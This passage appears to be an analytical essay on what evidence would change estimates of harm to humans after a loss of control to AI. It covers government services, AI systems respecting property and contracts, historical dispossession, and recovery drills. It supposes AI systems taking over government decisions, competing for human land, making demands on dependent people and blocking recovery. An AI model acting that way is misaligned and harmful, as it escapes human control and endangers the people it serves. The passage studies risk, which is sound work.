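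Some evidence could come from the first people to lose their economic importance. If AI took over most of the work in a region, and the government kept paying for schools and hospitals even after residents had lost much of their political influence, that would be a reason to lower the conditional risk. If services got worse as soon as the government no longer needed residents' taxes or votes, that would be a reason to raise it. The evidence would be better if AI systems were already making most of the government's decisions, because human officials may help people out of sympathy that the AI systems would not share.

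Wide ownership of land and energy should lower the conditional risk, provided that AI systems respect the property of parties who cannot defend it. If powerful AI systems honoured their contracts with much weaker ones, including older models that nobody uses any more, that would be only modest evidence of this, because a rule that protects old AI systems might still exclude humans. It would be more reassuring if they also kept contracts with humans that no court could enforce.

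Historical cases should change the estimate to the extent that they resemble the expected loss of control. Another case of settlers destroying a people for its land should raise the estimate more if AI systems are likely to compete for the land that humans live on, and less if they will mostly operate elsewhere. Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence about the risk after a loss of control, since humans have not yet lost control to AI.

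Finally, people can test how well they would recover. A city could run its water supply without AI for a week, or a country could check whether it still had enough engineers to restart its power grid. Success should lower the estimated chance that a disaster would be permanent, at least if AI systems would not actively prevent the recovery. If nobody could restart the grid, both the probability of losing control and the conditional risk should go up, because people who depend on AI systems for electricity would find it harder to refuse the systems' demands or survive without them.
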